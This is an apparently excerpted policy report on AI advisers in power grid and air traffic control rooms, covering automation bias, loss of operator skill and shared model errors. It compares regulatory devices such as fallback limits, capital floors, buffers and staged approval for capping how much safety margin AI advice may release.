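At Byron and in Ohio, people relied on instruments that displayed a number or sounded an alarm. An AI adviser can also forecast events and recommend actions, so its users have more to check. By late 2026, grid and air traffic authorities had put a few such systems into daily use and were testing others.

### What is in use and what is on trial

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a system called SMART in the airspace around Washington on 21 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that the agency is extending it to all 22 of its en route control centres. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists study its output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command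 centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to follow the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

Three groups of people therefore see a recommendation before it affects a flight. If all three rely on the same forecast, they offer less protection than three independent checks would, and the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists a "single shared real-time picture" among the benefits.

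The same fact sheet says SMART will create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, criticizes today's system for leaving large amounts of available airspace unused. So the agency planned to use the added capacity before it had the system. Filling empty airspace does not necessarily bring aircraft closer together, and spreading flights out could even reduce crowding. The safety margin most at risk is probably the controllers' spare attention.

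Suppose the controllers of one sector can handle 18 aircraft at once, and the error in traffic forecasts has a standard deviation of 3 aircraft. A manager who keeps a margin of two standard deviations plans for 12. If SMART halved the forecast error, she could plan for 15 with the same calculated chance of overload. But if an unforecast thunderstorm then pushed five extra aircraft into the sector, it would have 20 instead of 17, which is more than the controllers can handle.

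By 10 November, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, or three or four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency, not how busy the controllers were. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the system until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the nationwide expansion 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the members' questions about testing and training.

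Some grid operators already use machine learning in live operation to set reserve, the generating capacity they keep ready in case demand is higher, or wind and solar output lower, than forecast. Reserve is a safety margin, so this AI advice directly concerns the margin's size. Wang's *MISO Uncertainty Management* describes two such uses at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. One sets the reserve for forecast errors that appear between 30 minutes and three hours ahead, and the other sets a margin for the next day. *Dynamic reserve* (2026) explains that MISO feeds its reserve requirements into the electricity market. Belgium's grid operator was sizing some of its reserves daily by 2021, according to Elia's *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021).

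Britain's operator, NESO, has built similar models. *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that the models predicted reserve needs better than the existing method, which relies on statistics of past errors. *Regional Reserve (DRS)* describes a follow-up project that extended the approach to different parts of the country. NESO lists both projects as complete, but that doesn't mean the control room follows the models' advice. NESO is also developing a larger system, Volta, to help engineers decide which power stations to run. Woodhouse (2026) lists better situational awareness among Volta's features, and NESO's *Volta Programme* gives lower balancing costs as one of its ultimate aims.

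Other tools help operators handle information. The California grid operator, CAISO, has tested an assistant called Genie on requests to take equipment out of service. Genie's vendor said "we're not really doing predictions here", according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A US government laboratory has built a research prototype, eGridGPT, which combines a language model with grid simulations. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) says it is meant to give operators recommendations and help them with floods of 1,000 alarms an hour.

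| System | Status | What it advises on | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Live | Routes and departure times | Local air traffic managers |
| MISO's reserve models | Live | How much reserve to hold | Market software and operators |
| NESO's reserve models | Completed projects | How much reserve to hold, and where | Control engineers |
| Volta | In development | Which power stations to run | Control engineers |
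| Genie | Pilot | Planned outages | Operators |
| eGridGPT | Research prototype | Alarms and outage studies | Operators |

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert, without checking other evidence. FirstEnergy's operators made that assumption when their alarms stopped working.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. At one point a computer message reported an engine fire, though the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots had said beforehand that such a message wouldn't be enough on its own to diagnose a fire, but they shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The pilots also missed about half of the errors that the automation made without warning.

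Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that pointed out conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close to each other). When the tool was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it failed to point out a conflict, they were less likely to notice it than controllers working without the tool. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

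These were simulations of systems that are now decades old. A more recent experiment used advice presented as coming from AI, but it tested doctors rather than control-room operators. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
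|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Long | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misread most of the wrongly labelled cases. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which would be far too many in a control room, although people might be even less watchful if errors were rarer.

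Operators don't always trust automation too much. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 real conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres, 45% of which were false. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In a simulation by Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), controllers rejected some advice that, unknown to them, replayed their own earlier solutions.

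Whether an adviser helps overall depends on how often it misses a hazard. Suppose operators working alone catch 90% of hazards. With an adviser, they catch 98% of those it flags but only 60% of those it doesn't. The adviser then has to flag at least 79% of hazards to do more good than harm. If it flags 95%, operators miss 3.9% of hazards instead of 10%, and slightly more than half of the hazards they miss are among the 5% the adviser didn't flag.

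That would be a large gain, but a company could cancel it by running close to the limit for about two and a half times as many hours.

### Losing the practice needed to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation usually leaves people with the cases its designers couldn't handle. Operators have to take over when something unusual happens, but they have little recent practice because the automation does the routine work. They also know less about the current state of the system than if they had been controlling it themselves. A very reliable system may need the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

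Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation switched off, the pilots could still fly and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The work of a grid operator or traffic manager is more like these tasks than like handling the controls.

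There is some evidence that AI advice has the same effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The fall took only a few months to appear, though differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it, because the study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random.

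Loss of practice matters for margins because a fallback limit depends on staff still being able to work without the adviser. Suppose an AI adviser lets planners handle 15 aircraft in a sector instead of 12. When the adviser fails, going back to 12 restores the old level of safety only if the planners can still predict traffic as well as they used to. After several years of using it, they may need a limit of 10.

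### How an AI adviser differs from a sensor

A good sensor's error is usually similar from one day to the next, but an AI model's stated confidence is learned from past data and can become unreliable when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image and text classifiers and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. The models became less accurate, as expected, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match. A standard correction that made confidence reliable on familiar data stopped working on unfamiliar data. Some methods remained more reliable, particularly combining several separately trained models.

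Grids are changing in ways that make past data a less reliable guide. MISO developed its reserve models because renewable power, data centres and extreme weather were making its needs harder to predict. A model that learns quickly from new data may cope with gradual growth in data centres, but it has less relevant data to draw on when several large ones disconnect in the same second for the first time.

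Many sites may share one model and therefore its errors. Suppose each of 22 control centres has a bad traffic forecast on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, at least one centre has a bad forecast on about 20% of days, but its neighbours can usually take the extra traffic. If all 22 use one model that fails everywhere at once, bad forecasts occur on only 1% of days, but on those days no centre has an accurate forecast. The average number of bad forecasts is the same in both cases. Banks that rely on the same risk model have a similar problem.

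A British air traffic failure that did not involve AI shows how a backup can fail when it shares software with the main system. On 28 August 2023 an airline submitted a valid flight plan in which two distant waypoints had the same abbreviation. The main system for processing flight plans at NATS, the air traffic company, could not handle it. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, and both systems shut down within 20 seconds. NATS restricted traffic while staff entered plans by hand, which disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys but kept aircraft safely apart. The failure was obvious, so staff knew they had to switch to a lower traffic limit.

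Shared errors that nobody notices are worse. Hundreds of American hospitals used the same commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at one large hospital system and found that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It also distinguished them from other patients much less well than its developer had reported. These results can't show how the model performed elsewhere, but every hospital that relied on the developer's figures had the same reason to be overconfident.

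An AI adviser's reasons can also be hard to audit. Engineers could eventually trace Byron's error to noise and swirling water because they understood how the meter converted a time delay into a flow reading. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways its developers can't describe. NESO reports that its control room would accept a recommended reserve level only if it came with an explanation. The developers therefore estimated how much each input had pushed the recommendation up or down, and the control room's engineers liked the result.

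Such explanations would help an engineer notice, for example, that an impossible wind forecast was behind a low recommendation. But they describe the model's calculation, not the grid, so a wrong but plausible input produces a plausible explanation. They may also make people less critical. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made non-experts more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

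### Hazards people miss, cross-checks and more caution

The best argument for AI advisers is that people already miss a great deal. No operator can read an alarm every 3.6 seconds, let alone decide what each one means. NLR also suggests using eGridGPT to automate outage studies and run 1,000 scenarios in half an hour. A grid with 5,000 components has about 12.5 million possible pairs of failures, and studying them all at that speed would take some 260 days. Operators would still have to rely on the system, or on their own judgement, to choose which pairs to study.

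An adviser can also check sources of information against each other. GovTech reports that Genie compares planned outages with earlier ones involving the same equipment and flags mismatches to operators. A similar tool at Byron might have put together, years earlier, the warning signs that Rebstock listed in 2003, though Exelon's staff would still have had to act on them.

The reserve models are the clearest example of how an adviser can recommend more caution. Slides published by ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, describe how MISO turns its predictions into a next-day margin. On low-risk days, MISO aims to cover 90% of forecast errors, with a margin of 1.6 standard deviations. The margin rises to 2.0 on medium-risk days and 2.6 on high-risk days. MISO therefore uses a larger multiple of the error when the error itself is likely to be larger, whereas the operator in the invented power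 line example kept the same multiple in all conditions.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1,000 megawatts on a low-risk day and 2,000 on a high-risk one, and errors follow a bell curve.

| Actual risk | Predicted risk | Margin | Chance that the shortfall exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1,600 MW | 5.5% |
| High | High | 5,200 MW | 0.5% |
| High | Low | 1,600 MW | 21% |

An operator with a fixed margin of 3,000 megawatts would have a 6.7% chance of falling short on the high-risk day, so correct advice makes that day much safer. But if the model wrongly predicts low risk, the chance is 21%, three times as high as with the fixed margin. On low-risk days, an operator who follows the advice saves money by holding less reserve than the fixed margin. Falling short doesn't usually mean a blackout, since the operator can often start other plants or import power.

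NESO's stated aim was to avoid holding excess reserve while staying within its accepted level of risk. The Smith Institute, whose staff developed the first model, reports in *National Energy System Operator* that engineers can change that level to suit the situation. A worried engineer can therefore ask for more reserve than usual, but an engineer under pressure to save money can also ask for less. Recording the chosen settings would be one of the easiest ways to detect drift.

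A large medical trial shows that an organisation can relax a safeguard when it adopts AI advice and still get better results. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to normal screening or to screening in which AI scored each image, two radiologists read the highest-risk images, and one read the rest. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings but found 29% more cancers. The hospitals had given up the second reader mostly where the AI's scores indicated it was least needed. They also measured the consequences, which is harder in a control room because blackouts and collisions are much rarer than cancers.

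### New York's audit and what holds utilities back

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the order as an audit covering gas, water and electricity. According to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (Afreen, 2026), utilities must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and the first reports were due within 60 days.

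The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools carry risks. The concerns included privacy and false information from AI models. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

The uses named in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) are inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Most of these don't determine how close to their limits utilities run power lines. An inventory could reveal that several control rooms depend on the same model, which no single utility would notice. To find out whether AI had reduced a safety margin, the commission would also have to ask which operating limits each utility had changed since adopting the system, and by how much.

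Arizona's regulator opened an inquiry in March with a more favourable emphasis. The inquiry will explore how utilities could bring AI into the daily operation of their plants and distribution systems (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026).

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that inconsistent outputs and the inability to audit them limit other uses. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This fits the IEA survey in which far fewer grid operators used AI widely for real-time operations than for maintenance.

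NESO's developers struggled to get control engineers' opinions because the engineers work shifts and are often too busy to attend meetings. NESO eventually seconded one engineer to the office, who still worked a control-room shift each week and could collect feedback from colleagues. CAISO's pilot began with several months of listening sessions involving more than 200 staff. Without such feedback, developers may never find out how operators use the advice.

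### A trial that would measure the margin

No published study seems to have measured both the advice AI gave control-room operators and the safety margin they then kept. The experiments on automation bias measured whether people made the right decision, but participants could not run closer to a limit over weeks or months. NESO's tests measured how many megawatts of reserve the model would save and how well it covered the risk. Such tests on past data can show that an operator could hold less reserve and run short less often, but not what engineers would do with the advice.

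A trial on power lines could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would randomly assign shifts to three conditions. In the first, operators would see only the fixed limit. In the second, an AI adviser would warn them when the true limit was below the fixed one, but would never show spare capacity. In the third, the adviser would give these warnings and show spare capacity. Sensors that the adviser didn't use would record how close each line came to its true limit. If operators kept a larger margin with warnings alone than with the full display, the difference would be the margin lost by showing spare capacity.

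The researchers could measure how often lines run with less than a chosen margin instead of waiting for accidents. Suppose this normally happens in 5% of hours, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. If every hour were independent, they would need about 2,200 hours per condition. Hours within a shift resemble each other, so about 1,240 eight-hour shifts per condition is more realistic. Comparing two conditions would take a single control room about two and a quarter years, or ten control rooms 12 weeks. Including the third condition would make the trial 50% longer.

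Operators who saw the spare capacity on Monday might remember it on Tuesday, so it would be safer to assign whole weeks or whole control rooms rather than single days, though the trial would take longer. Every few months, the operators would also spend a session in a simulator, where the advice would be wrong in some sessions and disappear in others. Comparing their results with those of colleagues who had never used the adviser would reveal any automation bias or loss of practice.

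Testing the company's response would require a second phase, because operators can't run a line above its current rating until the company raises it. In the first phase, the company would leave ratings and customer connections unchanged. In the second, it would let planners use the adviser's records to raise limits or connect customers on a randomly chosen half of the lines, and it would follow all the lines for several years. If margins shrank only on the chosen half, the cause would be the planners' decisions, not the operators' behaviour.

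## Rules that limit how much margin may be released

Until somebody runs such a trial, companies and regulators must decide how much margin to release without knowing how operators and planners will respond. Rules for reactors, grids, banks and clearing houses already limit such releases, and an invented example makes them easier to compare. In the example, a power line has a fixed limit of 1,000 amperes. The company's standard calculation, which doesn't use AI, shows that the line could carry 1,300 amperes in today's weather, so the safety margin is 300 amperes. An AI adviser proposes raising the limit by 15%, to 1,150 amperes, which would halve the margin.

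### Fallback limits

In 2017 the NRC let the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania produce about 1.66% more heat because they had accurate ultrasonic meters. If a meter degrades or fails and staff can't fix it within 72 hours, operators have to reduce power. The first three columns of the table come from the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2017).

| State of the meters | Largest error in power | Permitted power | Power plus error |
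|---|---|---|---|
| All normal | 0.34% | 4,016 MW | 4,030 MW |
| One or more degraded, none failed | 0.5% | 4,010 MW | 4,030 MW |
| Any failed | 2.0% | 3,951 MW | 4,030 MW |

The last column is the same in every row because the plant's accident analyses assumed 4,030 megawatts. When the measurement becomes less accurate, the plant reduces its power by exactly enough to offset the extra error.

The NRC accepted the 72 hours because in the meantime operators can use the old venturi meters, adjusted to match the last good ultrasonic reading. Deposits in a venturi make it read too high, so any drift should leave the reactor below its limit. That reasoning would fail if a deposit came loose during those three days, since the venturi would then read too low.

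Falling back reduces the heat output of each Peach Bottom reactor by 65 megawatts, or 1.6%, which other power stations can easily replace. GSE Solutions' *Measurement Uncertainty Recapture (MUR) Services*, a page by a company that sells help with these meters, provides some evidence that plants follow such rules, because it mentions plants that reduced power because of instrument failures. But the rule takes effect only when the meter's own diagnostics raise an alarm, so it would not have helped at Byron and Braidwood, where the staff believed that the faulty meters were working.

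Order 881 (Federal Register, 2022) sets a similar rule for grid companies. A company that can't get its hourly temperature-adjusted rating must use the seasonal one. It may also temporarily use a different rating for safety or reliability if it records the reason and when the change began and ended. It must keep at least five years of records showing which rating applied when.

The seasonal rating is sometimes less cautious than the hourly one. If Great River Energy had lost its temperature data during the warm winter of its trial, switching to the seasonal rating would have raised the line's limit by almost 10% on average. A safer rule would use the lower of the seasonal rating and the last reliable hourly rating.

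Under a fallback rule alone, the operator could use all 150 amperes of margin while the AI adviser worked, but would have to give them up when it failed. She couldn't wait 72 hours to do so, because an overloaded wire can get too hot in 5 to 20 minutes. She would need a way, prepared in advance, to move 150 amperes to other lines within about five minutes, and those lines would need enough spare capacity to carry the added current.

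### The Basel floor

International bank rules limit how far a bank can use its own models to lower its required capital. Under the 2017 reforms to the Basel III agreement, a bank adds up its assets twice, weighting them first by its models' estimates of risk and then by standard weights set by regulators. If the first total is less than 72.5% of the second, the bank must use 72.5% of the second instead. Its models can therefore lower its required capital by at most 27.5% from the level set by the standard weights.

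OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, has used some kind of capital floor since 2008, when it first let banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements. One purpose of the floor, according to OSFI's *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note*, is to stop those requirements from falling too far in good times.

Countries have adopted the latest version unevenly. The dates for Japan, the EU and Britain come from Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a discussion among regulators and bankers.

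| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Japan | Large banks have applied the reforms in full since March 2024 |
| EU | Reforms began in January 2025, with temporary relief from the floor |
| Britain | Reforms begin in January 2027, with the full floor due by 2030 |
| Canada | Floor held at 67.5% until further notice |
| United States | Regulators have rejected the floor |

Wilkes (2026) reports in *Europe's next chore* that the American decision leaves the EU with difficult choices. One is to make the temporary relief permanent, which would give European banks the largest cut by 2033, according to Walker (2026) in *Rewriting the output floor*. In its *Statement from the Superintendent of Financial Institutions*, Canada's OSFI promises banks at least two years' notice before the floor starts rising again.

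Banks say the output floor is expensive. Scotiabank (2024), which had an interest in a high estimate, estimated that Canadian banks might have to shed up to $270 billion of risk-weighted assets to meet it by mid-2026, which would reduce lending by about 9% of GDP. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied did lend more after their requirements fell, so one speaker at the Eurofi discussion went too far in replying to such arguments that no peer-reviewed evidence shows a trade-off between capital requirements and lending. The floor also leaves most banks unaffected. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports figures from the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, showing that the floor was set to bind about a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

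The German study provides a rough test of whether a floor would work. For the safest quarter of loans, the banks' models required €1.90 of capital per €100, while actual defaults justified €6.10. If the standard requirement is €8 for every loan, a 72.5% floor on each loan would be €5.80, which would have corrected almost the whole error. But the Basel floor applies to a bank's total. A bank with equal amounts in all four risk groups would have needed an average of €6.50 under its models, while actual defaults justified €9.40. The floor would not have raised this bank's requirement, because high requirements on risky loans kept the average above €5.80 despite the low ones on safe loans.

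A grid company should therefore apply a floor to each line, because an average over the whole grid could look cautious while one line ran with almost no margin. In the invented case, 72.5% of the 300-ampere margin is about 218 amperes, so the highest permitted limit is 1,082 amperes, which releases 82 of the 150 amperes. The floor depends on the company's standard calculation, so it would lose much of its value if the company also used the adviser to update that calculation.

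### A buffer to use under stress

A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers in a financial market and takes collateral from both, in case one of them can't pay. It calculates the collateral partly from recent price movements, so it asks for less when markets are calm and suddenly asks for more when they become turbulent. Its members may then have to sell investments in a falling market.

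EU rules from 2013 require clearing houses to use at least one of three remedies. They can collect at least 25% more margin than the calculated amount and let that buffer run down temporarily when the calculated amount rises sharply. They can also give periods of market stress at least a 25% weight in the calculation, or set a minimum margin based on ten years of price movements.

Suppose the calculated collateral is $100 million and a crisis raises it to $160 million. Members who have already paid a 25% buffer, for a total of $125 million, have to find only $35 million at once instead of $60 million. However, the extra $25 million sits idle in normal times, and members have to rebuild the buffer after a crisis. Because the buffer is a percentage of the calculated collateral, it is also too small when the calculation is too low. If a faulty model calculates $50 million when the right amount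 is $100 million, the clearing house collects only $62.5 million.

There is little clear evidence on how well these buffers work. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, clearing houses worldwide raised their collateral requirements by roughly $300 billion. Buffers evidently did not prevent a large increase, but that total includes clearing houses outside the EU and others that had chosen a different remedy, and nobody knows how much larger the increase would have been without buffers.

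The rule would add 25% to the 150-ampere margin that the adviser wants to keep for the power line. The normal limit would be 1,112 amperes, and the operator could use the added 38 amperes in an emergency, such as the loss of a neighbouring line. She would record when and why she did so, and return to 1,112 as soon as the emergency ended.

### Independent checks and the power to go back

The first three rules give little guidance on how a company would discover that its adviser was wrong. To find out, it needs measurements that don't depend on the adviser, and someone with the authority to act on them.

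Byron had to make such a check again after it replaced its faulty clamp-on meters. Between May and September 2011, the new in-line meter on Byron 1 showed constant power while several other instruments showed a rise of 0.2% to 0.3%. Exelon, the manufacturer and outside engineers investigated until April 2012 without finding a clear cause. According to a draft NRC evaluation in Holden's *Braidwood/Byron MUR Package for Proprietary and Factual Error Review* (2014), NRC staff audited the investigation and did not accept the assumptions behind one part of it, but their own calculations led to the same conclusion. They decided that the new meter was right and that a chemical added to the water to control deposits had probably affected the old venturis.

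The check took a lot of work, and the suspected problem with the new meter turned out to be a false alarm. The check also came before the reactors got their licensed power increase, when a delay still did fairly little harm. Exelon's *Request for License Amendment Regarding Measurement Uncertainty Recapture (MUR) Power Uprate* (2011) asked for approval by the end of June 2012, but the NRC was still drafting its evaluation in January 2014. The delayed increase was 58 megawatts of heat per reactor, more than four-fifths of the old allowance for measurement error.

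Released margin is much harder to restore once people are using it. Fort Calhoun quickly got its old power limit back, but it had not yet used the increase. North Atlantic authorities review the collision risk every year but have kept the closer spacing, despite almost always missing the target for vertical risk. In banking, Canada has stopped raising its floor, and the EU may make its temporary relief permanent.

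An allowance for error can also be restored without operation returning to its earlier level. According to the NRC, Peach Bottom first used its better meters to justify a small power increase in 2002. For a much larger increase in 2014, the analyses again allowed 2% for measurement error, ignoring the meters' greater accuracy. By then the permitted power had risen by 437 megawatts, and in 2017 the plant used most of the restored allowance for the increase described above.

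A regulator can make reversal easier by releasing the margin in stages. The *Capital Adequacy Requirements Guideline (2026)* from OSFI, the Canadian regulator, describes a proposal under which a bank with newly approved models would start with a floor of 95%. Each later assessment could lower the floor by at most 7.5 percentage points, so a bank would need at least four assessments to reach 67.5%. Banks asked for a starting floor of 90% and steps of 10 points, and OSFI changed the starting level in response.

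Staged approval for the AI adviser could allow 1,050 amperes in the first year, 1,100 in the second and 1,150 in the third. Each approval would expire after a year unless independent sensors had confirmed the adviser's estimates. The expiry date requires those who want to keep the higher limit to justify it, so that nobody has to argue for taking capacity away from people who already use it.

### What would happen to the 15%

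Suppose the standard calculation and the adviser both miss a sheltered stretch of the line, and the true limit is 1,100 amperes instead of 1,300. The old fixed limit would still have been safe, with 100 amperes to spare.

| Rule | Permitted limit | Released | Held back | Result with the hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback limit only | 1,150 A | 150 A | None | 50 A over |
| 25% buffer | 1,112 A | 112 A | 38 A | 12 A over |
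| 72.5% floor | 1,082 A | 82 A | 68 A | 18 A to spare |
| Staged approval, first year | 1,050 A | 50 A | 100 A | 50 A to spare |

These results depend on the size of the error, and at 250 amperes the floor would fail too. A fallback limit protects against a failure that somebody notices, while a floor or a slow release gives some protection against one that nobody notices. A company could combine all four and apply whichever limit is lowest at the time.

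| Rule | What the company logs | What restores the lower limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback limit | Each loss of data and how long the load took to fall | An alarm or missing data | The operator, following a written procedure |
| 25% buffer | Each use, with the reason and duration | The end of the emergency | The shift supervisor |
| 72.5% floor | The adviser's estimate and the standard one | Nothing, as the floor always applies | The regulator sets the percentage |
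| Staged approval | Independent readings and the limit in force | A failed check or the expiry date | The regulator, or safety staff who don't answer to the planners |

All these rules should apply only to increases. If the adviser warns that the line can carry just 900 amperes, the operator should be able to reduce the load at once.

### Objections

Holding back capacity costs money, and FERC issued Order 881 to make better use of the grid and lower costs for consumers, according to its *Docket No. RM20-16*. Holding back capacity can also reduce safety. On a 345-kilovolt line, the 68 amperes that the floor holds back could carry about 40 megawatts. During a heatwave, the operator might have to cut off customers to stay under the limit, or push the power onto other lines with less room. Emergency ratings partly solve this problem. Under Order 881, they apply for a set time and may accept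 some wear or damage to equipment. A company could therefore keep a cautious limit for ordinary days and a higher one for emergencies, as long as it could show from the log that emergencies weren't becoming routine.

Floors also reduce the reward for better measurement. Once the floor sets the line's limit at 1,082 amperes, a more accurate adviser earns the company nothing extra. At the Eurofi discussion, a banker complained of a similar effect on low-risk mortgages and loans to sound companies, and asked for relief from the floor's "disproportionate effects". The complaint has some merit, because a bank at its floor needs as much extra capital for a safe company loan as for a risky one with the same standard weight. Lowering the floor in steps for models with a good record would restore some of the reward, but those records mostly cover ordinary conditions, and the floor is meant to protect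 against unusual ones.

The most serious problem for fallback limits is that demand can grow to depend on the higher limit. If planners connect a data centre that needs 100 of the extra amperes, returning to 1,000 amperes means cutting off the data centre or another customer. Peach Bottom avoids this because it gives up only 1.6% of its power, whereas the line would lose 13%. Planners could avoid it by connecting customers only up to the fallback limit, or by requiring any customers beyond that limit to accept interruptions and testing every year that the interruptions work.

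### What AI guidance for grids and aviation adds

Current guidance covers parts of this, mainly oversight and record-keeping. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. It requires such systems to have automatic logs and human overseers who can disregard or reverse the output. A company might argue that an AI adviser meant to increase capacity isn't a safety component, even though it changes a safety margin. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It recommends keeping people responsible for safety decisions and planning for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. Such planning is close to a fallback limit, but the guidance leaves the operator to set the limit.

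In its 2024 guidance, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks developers to define the conditions in which a machine-learning system may operate, monitor whether it stays within them and record data for continuing safety assessments. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. Both fit well with staged approval. None of these documents caps the share of a safety margin that a company may release on an AI system's advice, or sets a date when the old limit returns unless somebody renews the new one.

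The closest precedent is EPRI's method of combining a nuclear plant's existing readings. The NRC evaluation treats it as an application of a digital twin, a computer model of a real plant that uses the plant's data. Because the method relies on known physical laws, reviewers could work out how it might fail. They would have less to check in a machine-learning adviser, which is a reason to release less margin at first.
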